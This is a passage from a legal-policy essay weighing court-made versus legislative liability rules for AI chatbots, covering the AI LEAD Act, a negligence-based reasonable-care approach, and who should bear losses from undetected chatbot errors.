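The best argument for leaving classification to courts is that a general definition has to cover very different systems. The AI LEAD Act would put a companion chatbot and a refinery alarm in one category. A judge, by contrast, can hear evidence about an app's age check and a sexual conversation in the same app, and treat them separately. Legislation also attracts lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

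Paul Ohm, a law professor, testified at Hawley's hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so he evidently did not want to leave the matter entirely to the courts. Lawsuits can show legislators where a rule is needed, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's case against OpenAI might do this.

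A legislature or court could also drop the categories and ask in every case whether the company took reasonable care. Nobody would then have to decide whether a filter or an answer counts as a product. Judge Kuhl preferred this negligence approach for social media, and Kaley won her case under it. Much of the AI LEAD Act already depends on reasonable care. Courts would still have to decide when a company owes a duty, and companies could still raise First Amendment defenses.

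Under this approach, people like the houseguest would bear the loss whenever careful testing had not revealed the mistake that hurt them. A legislature can openly debate whether the injured person or the company should pay for such accidents, but a judge may end up deciding this indirectly when ruling on whether a chatbot is more like a power tool or a book.
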